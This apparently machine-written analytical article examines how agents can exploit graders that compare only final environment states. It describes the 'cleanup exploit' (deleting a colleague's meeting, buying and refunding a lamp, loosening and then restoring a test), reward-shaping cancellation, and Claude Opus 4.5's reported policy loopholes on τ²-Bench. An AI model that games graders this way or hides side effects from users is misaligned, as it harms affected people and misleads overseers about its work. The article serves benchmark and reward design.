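# How agents exploit end-of-episode state comparison by undoing changes before grading

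## How agents are graded on the final state of their environment

Researchers train and test tool-using agents in simulated software. A tool-using agent is a language model that can call functions as well as write text, so it can look up an order, book a flight or delete a calendar entry. An *episode* is one run at one task, from the initial request until the user or the agent stops. In these simulations, the environment's *state* is mostly the contents of a database, and some of the agent's calls change it. The full sequence of states and actions is the *trajectory*. After the episode, a program called the grader assigns it a number, the *reward*. A benchmark averages rewards into a score, and reinforcement learning uses them to adjust the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A gap in the grader therefore distorts the benchmark score and the behaviour of any agent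 trained on its rewards.

An agent can do what the user wanted and still cause damage through *side effects*, which are changes the task did not call for, such as a second copy of a payment request or an edit to somebody else's record. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 frontier models, across 201 simulated office tasks, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs where the agent reached its goal. A grader therefore has to check two conditions, which *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) names using terms from the theory of program specification. The postcondition holds if the requested records exist with the requested values, and the frame condition holds if nothing else changed.

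End-of-episode state comparison tries to cover both by looking at the environment once, after the agent has stopped. A general form of the rule is

$$R = r(s_T) - \lambda \, d(s_T, s_{\text{ref}})$$

where $s_T$ is the final state, $r$ is the reward for having done the task, $s_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference state, $d$ is some measure of the distance between the two states, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance costs. Suppose $d$ counts the records that differ and $\lambda$ is 0.1. An agent that completes the task, for a task reward of 1, and leaves five stray changes behind scores 0.5. If it leaves none it scores 1. The trajectory matters only through the state it ends in.

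Most of the benchmarks described below give a pass or a fail, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ either at zero or so high that one unwanted difference cancels the task reward. Using a moderate $\lambda$ is more of a proposal. Abrich suggests adding a state comparison to the training reward as a penalty term, modeled on the side-effect penalties that AI-safety researchers have studied.

### The choice of reference

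The strictest reference is a gold database, the exact contents the database should have if the agent does everything right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an influential example. It gives the agent a customer-service job, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent talks to a customer (played by another language model), follows a written company policy, and reads or writes the database through a fixed set of tools. For each task, an annotator has recorded the correct write actions, and replaying them on a clean copy of the database produces the gold database.

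In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the only correct write to the database is the return of the bottle. The reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The first checks that the final database is identical to the gold database, and the second checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts, which in this task are two amounts of money. The agent may look up any information during the task.

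Yao and colleagues explain the first check by saying that the agent succeeds if the return is its only write. This is slightly stricter than the rule itself, because a write followed by its exact inverse also leaves the database identical. The difference may rarely matter in the retail tasks. Hsu and Lu (2026) rebuilt 18 of them in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* and note that their environment has no operation that restores an earlier state. τ-bench's rules also let a customer return or exchange a delivered order only once, though the agent can change a customer's address and could presumably change it back. In a calendar, by contrast, nearly every operation has an inverse.

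An exact match only makes sense if the task has exactly one correct outcome, which takes work to ensure. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and inspected the tasks with low success rates for instructions that a customer could read in two ways. They also concede that a full reward may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a good episode. For example, an agent might issue a return without first asking the customer to confirm, which violates the policy but leaves the database in the same state as if it had asked.

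Hand-written assertions, a looser kind of reference, are used in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps including Amazon, Venmo and Gmail. *ProST* (2025), which trains agents there, describes an engine with 457 API functions, 101 database tables and about 100 fictional people, and a grader that checks the final database against several assertions that AppWorld's developers wrote for the task. Some assertions check for the requested result, and others check for collateral damage. In one task, the agent must send Venmo payment requests to the coworkers who have not yet paid for a work dinner. According to Abrich, who read and tested the code, the assertions check which tables changed and that the agent neither edited nor deleted any existing request, and they match each new request to an expected share by its receiver.

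Assertions allow harmless variation because test writers can ignore fields that don't matter, but they check only what the writers thought to list. No assertion in the dinner task counted the new requests, so when Abrich repeated the last write of a correct run, one coworker received two requests and the run still passed. The same edit worked on a song-queue task, for a total of six wrongly passing runs across the audit's 48 tasks. Adding one assertion per task template to check the number of new records caught all six. Abrich chose these edits after reading the code, so six in 48 is not an estimate of how often real agents would wrongly pass. The AppWorld tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich planted missing or incorrect work. At least three published reinforcement-learning methods compute their reward from these tests, and by their formulas the run with the duplicate request would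 earn as much as the correct one. Abrich did not train an agent to test whether this matters in practice.

The most lenient rule asks only that the wanted changes be present. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Δτ-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,588 tasks in which the available tools keep changing, state it in one line:

$$\Delta^{\text{gold}} \subseteq \Delta^{\text{agent}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is a *state diff*, the list of records created, changed or deleted between two snapshots of the environment. The agent succeeds if its diff contains everything in the gold diff. Any additional change isn't penalized, so the frame condition doesn't apply and $\lambda$ is in effect zero. The telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) come close to this. The agent helps a customer repair a phone connection, and the grader consists only of assertions about the final state, such as that the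 service is connected. If no assertion mentions a setting, the agent can leave it in any condition.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) uses the state diff more strictly. It takes a snapshot of every table before and after the run and sorts the differences into inserts (records that exist only afterwards), deletes (records that existed only before) and updates (records with the same identifying key but new contents). It then compares the whole list with the changes the task should produce. Abrich calls this a closed-world check, in which any change not listed as expected counts against the agent.

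All of these graders treat the requested change as desirable. A penalty for side effects can instead compare the final state with the state in which the episode began. This reference is much easier to obtain because nobody has to work out a correct outcome in advance, but the program then counts every difference, including the changes the user asked for.

### Why designers grade the end and not the path

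The main reason to grade an agent on the final state is that a task usually has many correct solutions. A customer may word the same request in different ways, and an agent may look up the order before or after the customer record. A grader that required one reference sequence of calls would fail good runs for trivial reasons. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon et al., 2026) calls the approach "final-state evaluation" and accepts any trajectory that reaches the target state.

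The check also gives the same verdict every time, and it is fast, which matters because training can involve a very large number of episodes. In *RC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, one component of the reward is 1 if the final state equals the gold state and 0 otherwise. The program compares two hashes or tests the two states for equality. Having a person or a language model read the whole trajectory instead costs more and may miss a lot. Abrich cites a test in which the judge best at spotting harmful side effects, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, correctly named the type of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs with such side effects.

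Keren and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the final-state check ignores properties of the trajectory such as efficiency and the quality of the interaction. They add that τ-bench supports separate checks on actions, but that most tasks leave these out of the main reward. There is some evidence that leaving out checks on actions hurts training even where side effects are not the concern. In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a reward for reaching the right final database with a reward for matching a reference sequence of calls, and varied the balance. Agents trained on either reward alone scored lower on a standard function-calling benchmark than agents trained on a blend, and an equal weighting did best, at 41.38% accuracy.

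Still, comparison of final states remains common in new work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests agents on live copies of three business platforms, checks each platform before and after the run, and explicitly does not inspect the agent's actions. The first check ensures that an agent cannot pass by doing nothing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a golden state in all 507 of its business cases and flags leftovers such as duplicate records or changes to unrelated objects. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) requires an exact match on up to 1,000 tasks in which the agent first builds a small interface for the user. *OfficePrism* (2026) checks even the type of each stored field, because an agent can write a value that looks right and report success while the database holds the wrong kind of data. These papers improve how carefully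 the final state is checked, but a few benchmarks also check what happens before it. ToolSandbox, which is listed in the comparison in *When Interfaces Speak*, also grades intermediate milestones and forbids certain events during the run.

### Two failures in an office calendar

In an invented example, an assistant works in a simulated office calendar. The calendar stores a meeting as one record per attendee, and when someone deletes a meeting, it emails a cancellation notice to every attendee. After the episode, the grader compares the calendar's records with a reference, ignoring record identifiers and timestamps, and does not check anyone's inbox.

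In version A the user asks which meeting rooms seat twenty people and have video equipment. The search tool lists only rooms that are free at the chosen hour, and the most promising room is booked for a colleague's meeting with five attendees. The assistant deletes that meeting, runs the search, reads the room's details, and then recreates the meeting with the same title, hour, room and guests. It answers the user correctly. Because the user only asked a question, the correct final calendar is the original one, which the assistant has restored. The distance is therefore zero and the reward is 1, even though five people have received an email saying their meeting is cancelled. If the assistant had left the meeting deleted, five missing records at $\lambda = 0.1$ would have cut the reward to 0.5.

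This is the *cleanup exploit*, in which the agent causes a side effect during the episode and reverses it before grading so that it goes unpenalised. Whether it works depends on what the grader compares. Under the definitions in *Agent-Diff*, a meeting recreated with new identifiers would appear as five deletes and five inserts, unless the grader discards identifiers. If the calendar kept its notices in a table and the grader compared that table, the notices would also reveal the change. In AppWorld, Abrich's duplicate payment request left an extra notification behind in this way. Under the lenient rule in *Δτ-Bench*, the assistant would have no reason to clean up, because leftover changes are not penalised.

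In version B, the user asks the assistant to move a meeting with twelve attendees from Tuesday to Thursday. The assistant moves it, which changes all twelve attendees' records. The user wanted those changes too, because moving the meeting only in the organiser's calendar would be useless. A *requested change* therefore includes the effects the user wanted it to have. The assistant then moves the meeting back to Tuesday.

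This fails against a gold database that has the meeting on Thursday. If the penalty instead uses the starting calendar as its reference, the twelve altered records count as twelve deviations, which add a penalty of 1.2 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and moving the meeting back removes the whole penalty. Whether moving the meeting and then moving it back increases the agent's total reward also depends on when the agent collects its reward for the move. *Offsetting* means undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions to move back towards a baseline, the state the penalty uses for comparison. The term comes from research on impact measures, which are penalties for changing the environment more than a task requires. Offsetting is undesirable when it undoes the requested change, as it does here.

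The grader penalizes the assistant too little in version A, because the harm happened outside the records it compares, and too much in version B, where the user asked for the change. Restoring the colleague's meeting in A was a good thing to do, given that the assistant had already deleted it. The problems are the deletion itself and a grade that treats this assistant the same as one that never touched the meeting.

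Neither version involves tampering with the grader. Abrich excludes reward tampering, where an agent changes the reward process itself, from the audit by assuming that the agent acts only through the benchmark's normal actions and cannot reach the verifier or its evidence. The calendar assistant stays within those limits in both versions, so isolating the grader, a sensible defence against tampering, would make no difference here.

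The cleanup exploit is harder to distinguish from ordinary error correction. If the assistant deletes the wrong meeting by mistake, notices, and puts it back, it makes the same delete and create calls as in version A, and the same false notices go out. Designers want agents to recover from mistakes, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* deliberately allows an agent to recover from a failed call without losing marks. The difference is that in version A the assistant planned the deletion to get a search result, whereas the mistaken deletion gained it nothing. A grade that counted deletions might have deterred the planned one but would not have prevented the mistake. The final state doesn't show which kind of deletion occurred. In version A, an action log would at least show that a search ran between the delete and the create.

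## Why comparing two states misses what happened between them

The penalty $\lambda \, d(s_T, s_{\text{ref}})$ depends only on the trajectory's final state $s_T$, so every trajectory that ends in the reference state gets a penalty of zero. An agent that deletes a record and then restores it exactly therefore scores the same as one that never touched it.

Measuring the difference between states in more detail doesn't solve this problem. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark of simulated apps with many interdependent tools, stores each environment as a nested dictionary and counts the elements that should have stayed unchanged but didn't. The count uses only the initial, target and final states, so it misses any change the agent made and then undid.

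Final-state checks can miss many procedural violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) ran an automatic checker over 58 τ²-Bench runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had earned a perfect reward. The checker found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success", and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) cites an estimate that it affects 27–78% of the successes reported on τ-bench. The violations these papers describe include skipped policy checks, missing confirmations and made-up messages. They aren't changes that an agent made and then reversed, so the figures don't measure how common the cleanup exploit is.

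### Net change and gross change

Let $s_0$ be the starting state. The *net change* over an episode is the distance between its two ends, and the *gross change* adds up the distances between consecutive states:

$$N = d(s_0, s_T), \qquad G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d(s_t, s_{t+1})$$

If $d$ counts the records that differ between two states, an agent that deletes five records and then restores them makes a net change of 0 and a gross change of 10. If it leaves them deleted, both are 5.

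Gross change is never smaller than net change if $d$ obeys the triangle inequality, $d(a, c) \le d(a, b) + d(b, c)$, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A count of differing records obeys it, because a record that differs at the end must have changed in at least one step. Some plausible distances don't, such as the squared difference in a numeric field. With that distance, going from 0 to 2 by way of 1 gives a net change of 4 but a gross change of only 2.

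The gap $G - N$ includes changes the agent hid by undoing them, but it also includes innocent work. An agent that creates a draft email and revises it twice has a gross change of 3 and a net change of 1. The gap also depends on what counts as a step. The agents in *Agent-Diff* act by writing short Bash scripts, and one script can make many calls. If a grader took a snapshot after each script, an agent could delete and restore a record within a single script and the gross change would still be zero, so the grader would have to measure after every call.

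Penalizing gross change would create a different problem. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.5 if the agent leaves the five records deleted and 1.0 if it restores them. An agent that had deleted them by mistake would then do best to leave them deleted.

### Why signed payments at each step don't help

A designer might try to avoid this by paying for the direction of each change. The agent loses reward when a step takes it further from the reference and gets the same amount back when a step brings it closer. This gives feedback on every action and doesn't discourage repairs. Unfortunately, the payments add up to the original penalty:

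$$-\lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[ d(s_{t+1}, s_{\text{ref}}) - d(s_t, s_{\text{ref}}) \big] = -\lambda \big[ d(s_T, s_{\text{ref}}) - d(s_0, s_{\text{ref}}) \big]$$

Adding up the change in distance at each step gives a telescoping sum. Each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Because the starting distance is the same for every trajectory, the total depends only on the final state.

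Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The cancellation then needs a small correction. Define a *potential* for each state, here $\Phi(s) = -\lambda \, d(s, s_{\text{ref}})$, and pay $\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ at each step. The discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

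Suppose an agent starts in the reference state, causes a side effect with a penalty of 0.5, spends two steps using it, and then reverses it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rewards are as follows.

| Step | Discount weight | Plain signed payment | Potential-based payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause the side effect | 1 | −0.500 | −0.495 |
| Use it | 0.990 | 0 | +0.005 |
| Use it again | 0.980 | 0 | +0.005 |
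| Reverse it | 0.970 | +0.500 | +0.500 |
| Discounted total | | −0.015 | 0 |

The plain version leaves a net penalty of 0.015, because the agent recovers the penalty three steps after incurring it. That is small for how long the side effect lasted. The potential-based version leaves no net penalty.

The potential-based form comes from research on reward shaping, which means adding rewards to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding rewards of this form doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer picks. They wanted to prevent failures like one from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for riding towards a goal without punishing it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

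The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce this to a row of four states leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move gives −1, and each move towards the next state earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back earns $(-1 + 3) - 1 = 1$, so without discounting the agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the move back subtracts the 3 that the move forward added, and the pair of moves earns −2, as it would without a bonus. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), the shaping rewards around any cycle should sum to zero in the undiscounted case.

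This property is unsuitable for a side-effect penalty, because causing a side effect and reversing it is a cycle, and the designer wants that cycle to carry a net penalty. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding any other kind of reward for transitions may change which policies are optimal. A penalty for the cycle has to be of this other kind, and the designer adds it to change which policy is optimal. The stepwise inaction baseline, covered in a later section, is one attempt at such a penalty. It uses a new reference state at every step, so the terms no longer cancel.

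*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that when an episode ends, the leftover shaping term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ can change the agent's choice if different policies end in different states. In the paper's example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the zero-reward state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. The paper fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends.

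Setting the final potential to zero is good advice for someone who wants shaping to leave the task unchanged, but here the term it removes is the entire side-effect penalty. The last step cancels whatever penalty remains, so the agent isn't penalized even for a side effect it never reversed. If the designer keeps the final potential, the shaping rewards add up to a discounted version of the end-of-episode penalty.

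Signed payments might still affect how quickly an agent finds the exploit. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single steps in a cycle can still earn positive payments, as the last step does in the table. The paper also describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora for Q-learning, a method that estimates how good each action is in each state. If the estimates sit in a simple table and the agent picks actions by comparing them, adding the payments affects its behaviour in the same way as starting the estimates at the potential. The agent would then begin with low estimates for states that contain side effects, so it might take longer to try the cycle. But once it had learned accurate estimates, the payments would not make the cycle any less rewarding.

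### The price of a side effect

Suppose that a side effect lets the agent take a shortcut worth $g$ in extra reward, and that reversing it completely costs the agent $u$. After taking the shortcut, the agent can leave the side effect in place and pay $\lambda d$, or reverse it and pay $u$. An agent that maximises its reward picks the cheaper option, so the price of the side effect is

$$\min(\lambda d, \; u)$$

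and the shortcut is worth taking whenever $g$ is larger than this.

The reward $u$ that an agent loses by cleaning up is often small. If the task reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and cleanup delays the reward by two steps, then $u = 1 - 0.99^2$, or about 0.02. Suppose the penalty for leaving the mess is $\lambda d = 0.5$ and the shortcut is worth $g = 0.1$. Compared with doing the task properly, taking the shortcut and leaving the mess changes the agent's return by $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$. Taking the shortcut and cleaning up changes it by $0.1 - 0.02 = 0.08$, so this option gives the agent the highest return of the three.

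If $\lambda$ is ten times larger, an agent that takes the shortcut and leaves the mess nets $-4.9$, but one that cleans up still nets 0.08, because $\lambda$ multiplies a distance of zero. No value of $\lambda$ deters the shortcut while $u$ is below $g$. A pass-or-fail grade acts like a very large $\lambda$, so cleaning up still reduces the agent's return by only 0.02.

Lowering $\lambda$ can make the agent's behavior worse, because when $\lambda d$ is below 0.02, the agent gets more reward by leaving the mess than by cleaning it up. A designer who starts with a tiny penalty and increases it would see the leftover changes disappear once $\lambda d$ passes 0.02, and might conclude that the agent had stopped causing side effects, even though it was taking the shortcut as often as before.

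With these numbers, an agent has an incentive to undo its changes before grading. During training, though, it has to complete the whole sequence by chance before the reward can reinforce it, and that may never happen if the sequence is long or cleanup often fails.

### Harm that the snapshot doesn't record

An agent that completely undoes its changes often deserves no penalty. For example, changing a setting and then changing it back does no harm if nobody uses the setting in the meantime. The exploit does damage when the agent can restore the recorded state but the harm is outside that state.

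Notices are the simplest case. In the calendar example, the assistant restored the meeting but couldn't recall the emails. *Agent-Diff* runs replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and treats internal side effects such as notifications, analytics and caching as irrelevant to evaluation because the agent can't see them. This is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can use the software, but it means a replica can omit the part of the real service that would notify other people of a change the agent later reversed.

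Reading data is harder to catch. An agent could give itself access to a private folder, read the files and remove the access again. The permission record would be back to normal, but the agent would still have the contents of the files. Gross change would count the two permission edits but not the reading, which doesn't alter any record. If the agent had access from the start, both the net and the gross change would be zero.

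Comparing two states can also miss a temporary outage. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system in December 2025, after its coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputes this account, blaming misconfigured access controls and saying the event affected only a cost-management service in one of its 39 regions. Kiro was doing real work, not a graded task, so this wasn't a cleanup exploit. But if an agent did the same in a test and rebuilt the environment perfectly, comparing snapshots would show no difference.

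Gross change wouldn't capture the length of an outage either, because deleting and restoring a server counts the same whether the gap lasts a second or 13 hours. A designer could instead penalize distance multiplied by time, adding up $d(s_t, s_{\text{ref}}) \, \Delta t$ over the episode, where $\Delta t$ is how long each state lasts. This penalty would also be smaller when an agent repairs a mistake quickly, but it would still miss the emails and the private files.

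### Traces left by an imperfect restoration

Real software rarely returns to exactly the state it was in. A recreated record usually gets a new identifier, and an edited record gets a new timestamp. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance that remains after the agent has tried to clean up. The price becomes

$$\min(\lambda d, \; u + \lambda \varepsilon)$$

and $\lambda$ matters again. Suppose that cleanup fails completely one time in ten. With $\lambda d = 0.5$, trying to clean up costs $0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07$ on average, and the shortcut still gains 0.03. If the designer doubles $\lambda$, the cost rises to 0.12 and the shortcut no longer pays. If cleanup fails only one time in a hundred, $\lambda d$ has to exceed 8 to have the same effect. An honest agent that tries to repair a mistake faces the same risk of a large penalty.

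A grader can detect an undone change only if the change leaves a difference in a field the grader compares. In *Agent-Diff*, an agent that deleted a meeting and recreated it under a new key would fail the task, which matters because 53% of the benchmark's 60 calendar tasks involve a deletion. But the grader can ignore fields that vary from run to run, and the paper's example is `updated_at`, the time of a record's last edit. If an agent changes a meeting's title and then changes it back, the key and title match the original, so the meeting appears untouched when the grader ignores `updated_at`.

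Designers have a good reason to ignore timestamps, since they can't know in advance when an agent will make a correct edit. That reason doesn't apply to records the task gives the agent no cause to edit. The timestamps on those records should not change, and a grader could check this without looking at the trajectory. A changed timestamp would show that the record had been edited, though not how often or why. The check would also miss reads and any records the agent creates and then deletes.

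### Adding the action history

A timestamp records only a small part of what happened. A designer could put the whole action log into the state, replacing $s_t$ with the pair $(s_t, h_t)$, where $h_t$ lists every call so far. Because the log only grows, an agent that has acted can never return to the starting pair. The telescoping sum still depends only on its endpoints, but the final endpoint now includes a record of every call the agent made.

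This lets the comparison detect what happened between the two states only if the distance function uses the log. If $d$ compares the databases and ignores $h_t$, every penalty is the same as before. *Agent-Diff* is close to this. It saves full conversation traces and counts tool calls to study efficiency, but it bases all its verification on the state diff.

Comparing the whole log with a reference run would be too strict, which is why designers chose to grade the final state. A usable comparison has to pick out the parts of the log that matter. For example, it could apply a fixed penalty each time the agent deletes a record that the task didn't mention, even if the agent later restores it.

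*CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, grades about 90% of its tasks mainly by state diff. When the diff leaves the intended action ambiguous, the grader can also check the log for the right call with the right arguments, such as a call to create a bill. An agent could pass this check and still delete and restore an unrelated record. The benchmark has a list of forbidden changes meant to block destructive shortcuts, but it applies the list to the state diff, where a fully reversed deletion doesn't appear. To catch the deletion, the grader would have to search the log for calls that shouldn't be there.

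## Side effects that are reversed before grading

The price formula implies that an agent that can easily undo a side effect has a reason to cause one whenever it makes the task easier. But agents also clean up for ordinary reasons, so a log in which an agent creates something and later removes it isn't by itself evidence of an exploit. Four questions help distinguish exploits from ordinary cleanup: whether the change affected anyone before the agent reversed it, whether the user would have agreed to it, whether the agent restored everything, and whether it told the user.

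### Five hard cases

In each of these invented cases, the agent finishes with the compared records as it found them, apart from anything the user asked for.

A coding agent that writes a short script to reproduce a bug, runs it a few times, and deletes it at the end is not using a cleanup exploit, because the script was part of doing the task. Nobody else saw the file, anyone who hires a programmer expects some scratch work, and the user loses nothing if the agent never mentions it. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, lists throwaway scripts among patterns that look suspicious but that a reviewer should not flag. If a side effect is defined as a change the task did not call for, ordinary working steps have to count as called for.

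A temporary file that holds something sensitive can do harm even if the agent later deletes it. Suppose the agent exports a customer list to a shared folder so its script can read it, then deletes the export ten minutes later. The folder is back to its original state, but anyone who opened the file in those ten minutes still knows what was in it.

An agent might have to import ten thousand contacts into software that slows the import by making a backup after every batch. The agent turns backups off, imports the contacts, and turns backups on again. Nobody notices unless the database fails during the import, in which case other people lose an hour of work. Many users would agree to the change, but some would want it to wait until the evening, so the agent should ask first.

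A switch is about the easiest thing to restore completely, but restoring it doesn't undo what happened while it was changed. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that keeps the old version of an agent's system prompt, tools and weights so that an operator can undo a change by switching back. The restored agent behaved like the original in an equivalence test with a margin of one task in 20, but switching back could not take back the answers that the changed agent had already given to users.

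The calendar assistant from the earlier example, which deleted a colleague's meeting to get a search result and then recreated it, does badly on most of the questions. Five people received a false cancellation notice, and the colleague would hardly have agreed. If the assistant's answer to the user leaves all this out, nobody can correct it. Whether the restoration was complete depends on what counts as part of the state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

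- Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full.
- The party whose authority the agent uses must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If the guests count as outsiders, the recreated meeting fails the last condition. But Waghmare and Sufi rate actions that send incidental notifications by whether the underlying change is recoverable, so the deletion could still count as reversible. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification might rate it more severely, and their own ratings became stricter in a similar way when they checked them. Their draft list of 536 tools labeled 31 as exactly restorable. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31, only two tools in the whole sample got that label. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so this isn't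 independent evidence that the draft was wrong, but it suggests that "reversible" is hard to apply consistently.

Their experiments also show that comparing states can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. In SQLite, a common database program, an agent created a table and then dropped it, which left behind an empty internal bookkeeping table. A strict comparison would flag this table even though it harms nobody. In another test, someone else added a row to the agent's table before the agent dropped it. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, but the other person's row was gone. Restoring a file from a saved copy likewise brought back the original contents but erased a second writer's later work in both scenarios that included one. A merge procedure kept both people's work if they had edited separate paragraphs, and did not go ahead if their edits overlapped.

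When an agent makes a purchase and then reverses it, the main problem is consent. Suppose a user asks when a desk lamp would arrive, and the shop shows delivery dates only after checkout. The agent buys the lamp, reads the date, and cancels the order for a full refund. The user's balance ends up unchanged, but in the meantime the money was tied up and the shop was holding a lamp that another customer might have wanted. The user had only asked a question and would probably have refused the purchase. Waghmare and Sufi put actions that an agent can compensate for, but not exactly reverse, in a separate class. An action belongs there only if the remaining difference is bounded and acceptable to the party whose authority the agent uses, and they note that a refund alone doesn't show this.

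If the user had instead asked the agent to order three sizes of a shoe and return the two that didn't fit, the account would again show charges followed by refunds, but the user would have agreed to them. A grader that compared balances would miss the refunded purchases in both cases. One that compared lists of transactions would find them, but it would need the user's request to distinguish the shoes from the lamp.

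The last case is a coding agent whose fix fails a test. The agent might edit the test to print an intermediate value, run it, and revert the edit. That is ordinary debugging, and *FrogNano* also lists reverting one's own edits as legitimate. But the agent might instead loosen the test until the fix passes, save the output showing that everything passed, and put the original test back. This fully restores the repository (the project's collection of files) but leaves the user worse off, because they can no longer find the loosened test and learn not to trust the saved output.

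Loosening a test and then restoring it helps the agent only if the grader, or a person, relies on something produced during the run. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), graders for repository tasks run hidden tests on the final repository or on the agent's proposed patch. The agent's fix still has to pass those hidden tests, so passing a loosened one doesn't improve its grade. *Maco-RL* (2026), another report on training agents, describes restoring protected test files before scoring, so it makes no difference whether the agent restores them.

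A log can catch the edit even after the agent reverts it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) records every file write and treats any modification of a protected file as tampering. If the test file were protected, the debugging edit would also count as tampering, though an agent can avoid this by debugging on a copy.

Telling the user about a side effect doesn't reverse any harm, but it lets the user respond. If the calendar assistant had mentioned the false notices, the user could have written to the five guests. A grader that only compares databases doesn't reward this disclosure. The check on the agent's final message that *Willful Disobedience* describes in τ²-Bench wouldn't reward it either, because a correct answer about meeting rooms need not mention a deleted meeting.

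### The upgraded airline ticket

The closest documented case is in the *System Card* that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic ran the model on τ²-Bench, including its airline tasks, where the airline's policy forbids changing a basic economy reservation. When a customer asked for such a change, the agent could pass only by refusing.

Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule. The first was to cancel the reservation and book a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". The second was to upgrade the customer to a higher cabin, change the flight, and optionally downgrade the ticket afterwards. This relied on two rules that let passengers change their cabin class and allow flight changes on tickets above basic economy. In one example, the model reasoned, "This would be within policy!"

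With the optional downgrade, the reservation goes through these states:

| After | Cabin | Flight | Differences from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Basic economy | Original | 0 |
| Upgrade | Economy | Original | 1 |
| Flight change | Economy | New | 2 |
| Downgrade | Basic economy | New | 1 |

The final state could therefore include the changed flight but not the upgrade. Anthropic doesn't describe the final database, so this is an inference from the steps. If the simulated airline keeps a payment history, the fare difference would probably leave entries there. But a grader that compared only the cabin and the flight could not distinguish these steps from a direct change to the ticket.

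Reversing the upgrade didn't help the agent here. The grader expected a refusal, so the correct final state was the original reservation, and the new flight failed the comparison with or without the downgrade. Anthropic confirms that both loopholes lowered the model's score. An agent trying to pass the test would have left the ticket unchanged. This isn't a cleanup exploit as defined earlier, because the reversal removed no penalty, but it does show that a model can plan a temporary change, use it, and reverse it. Anthropic reports that the behaviour appeared without any instruction and persisted across several versions of the model saved during training.

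Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks (a footnote elsewhere in the card gives 67.9%) and 87.8% on a version that Anthropic had corrected. The loopholes account for an unknown share of this 17.7-point difference, because Anthropic corrected several other problems with the setup and grading at the same time and doesn't give a breakdown. The same corrections raised the older Claude Opus 4.1's score by 14.9 points, from 63% to 77.9%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by only 7.4.

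Others had also found faults in these tasks. The *Benchmark* page of HAL, an agent-testing project at Princeton University, offers a clean subset of 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. The project excluded tasks for problems such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, or answer keys that contradicted the policy. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since added many community fixes to its airline, retail and telecom tasks.

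Anthropic also tried rewriting the policy to state explicitly that the airline wanted to prevent any path to a modification. With this wording, the model stopped using the loopholes. The card gives no rates for this test.

One reading is that the model was giving legitimate help. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi calls the behaviour aligned as long as nobody has told the agent to follow the spirit of the rules, and argues that the airline should fix the rule if it doesn't like the result. He reports that human service staff have done the same for him in these exact situations, and quotes Anthropic's launch post, which praised the behaviour as creative problem solving. The model's reasoning also fits this reading. In one case, it called the situation of a customer who needed to reschedule after a death in the family "heartbreaking". Cancelling and rebooking isn't always against the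 designers' wishes either, since one example customer in the original airline tasks asks for this if a change is impossible.

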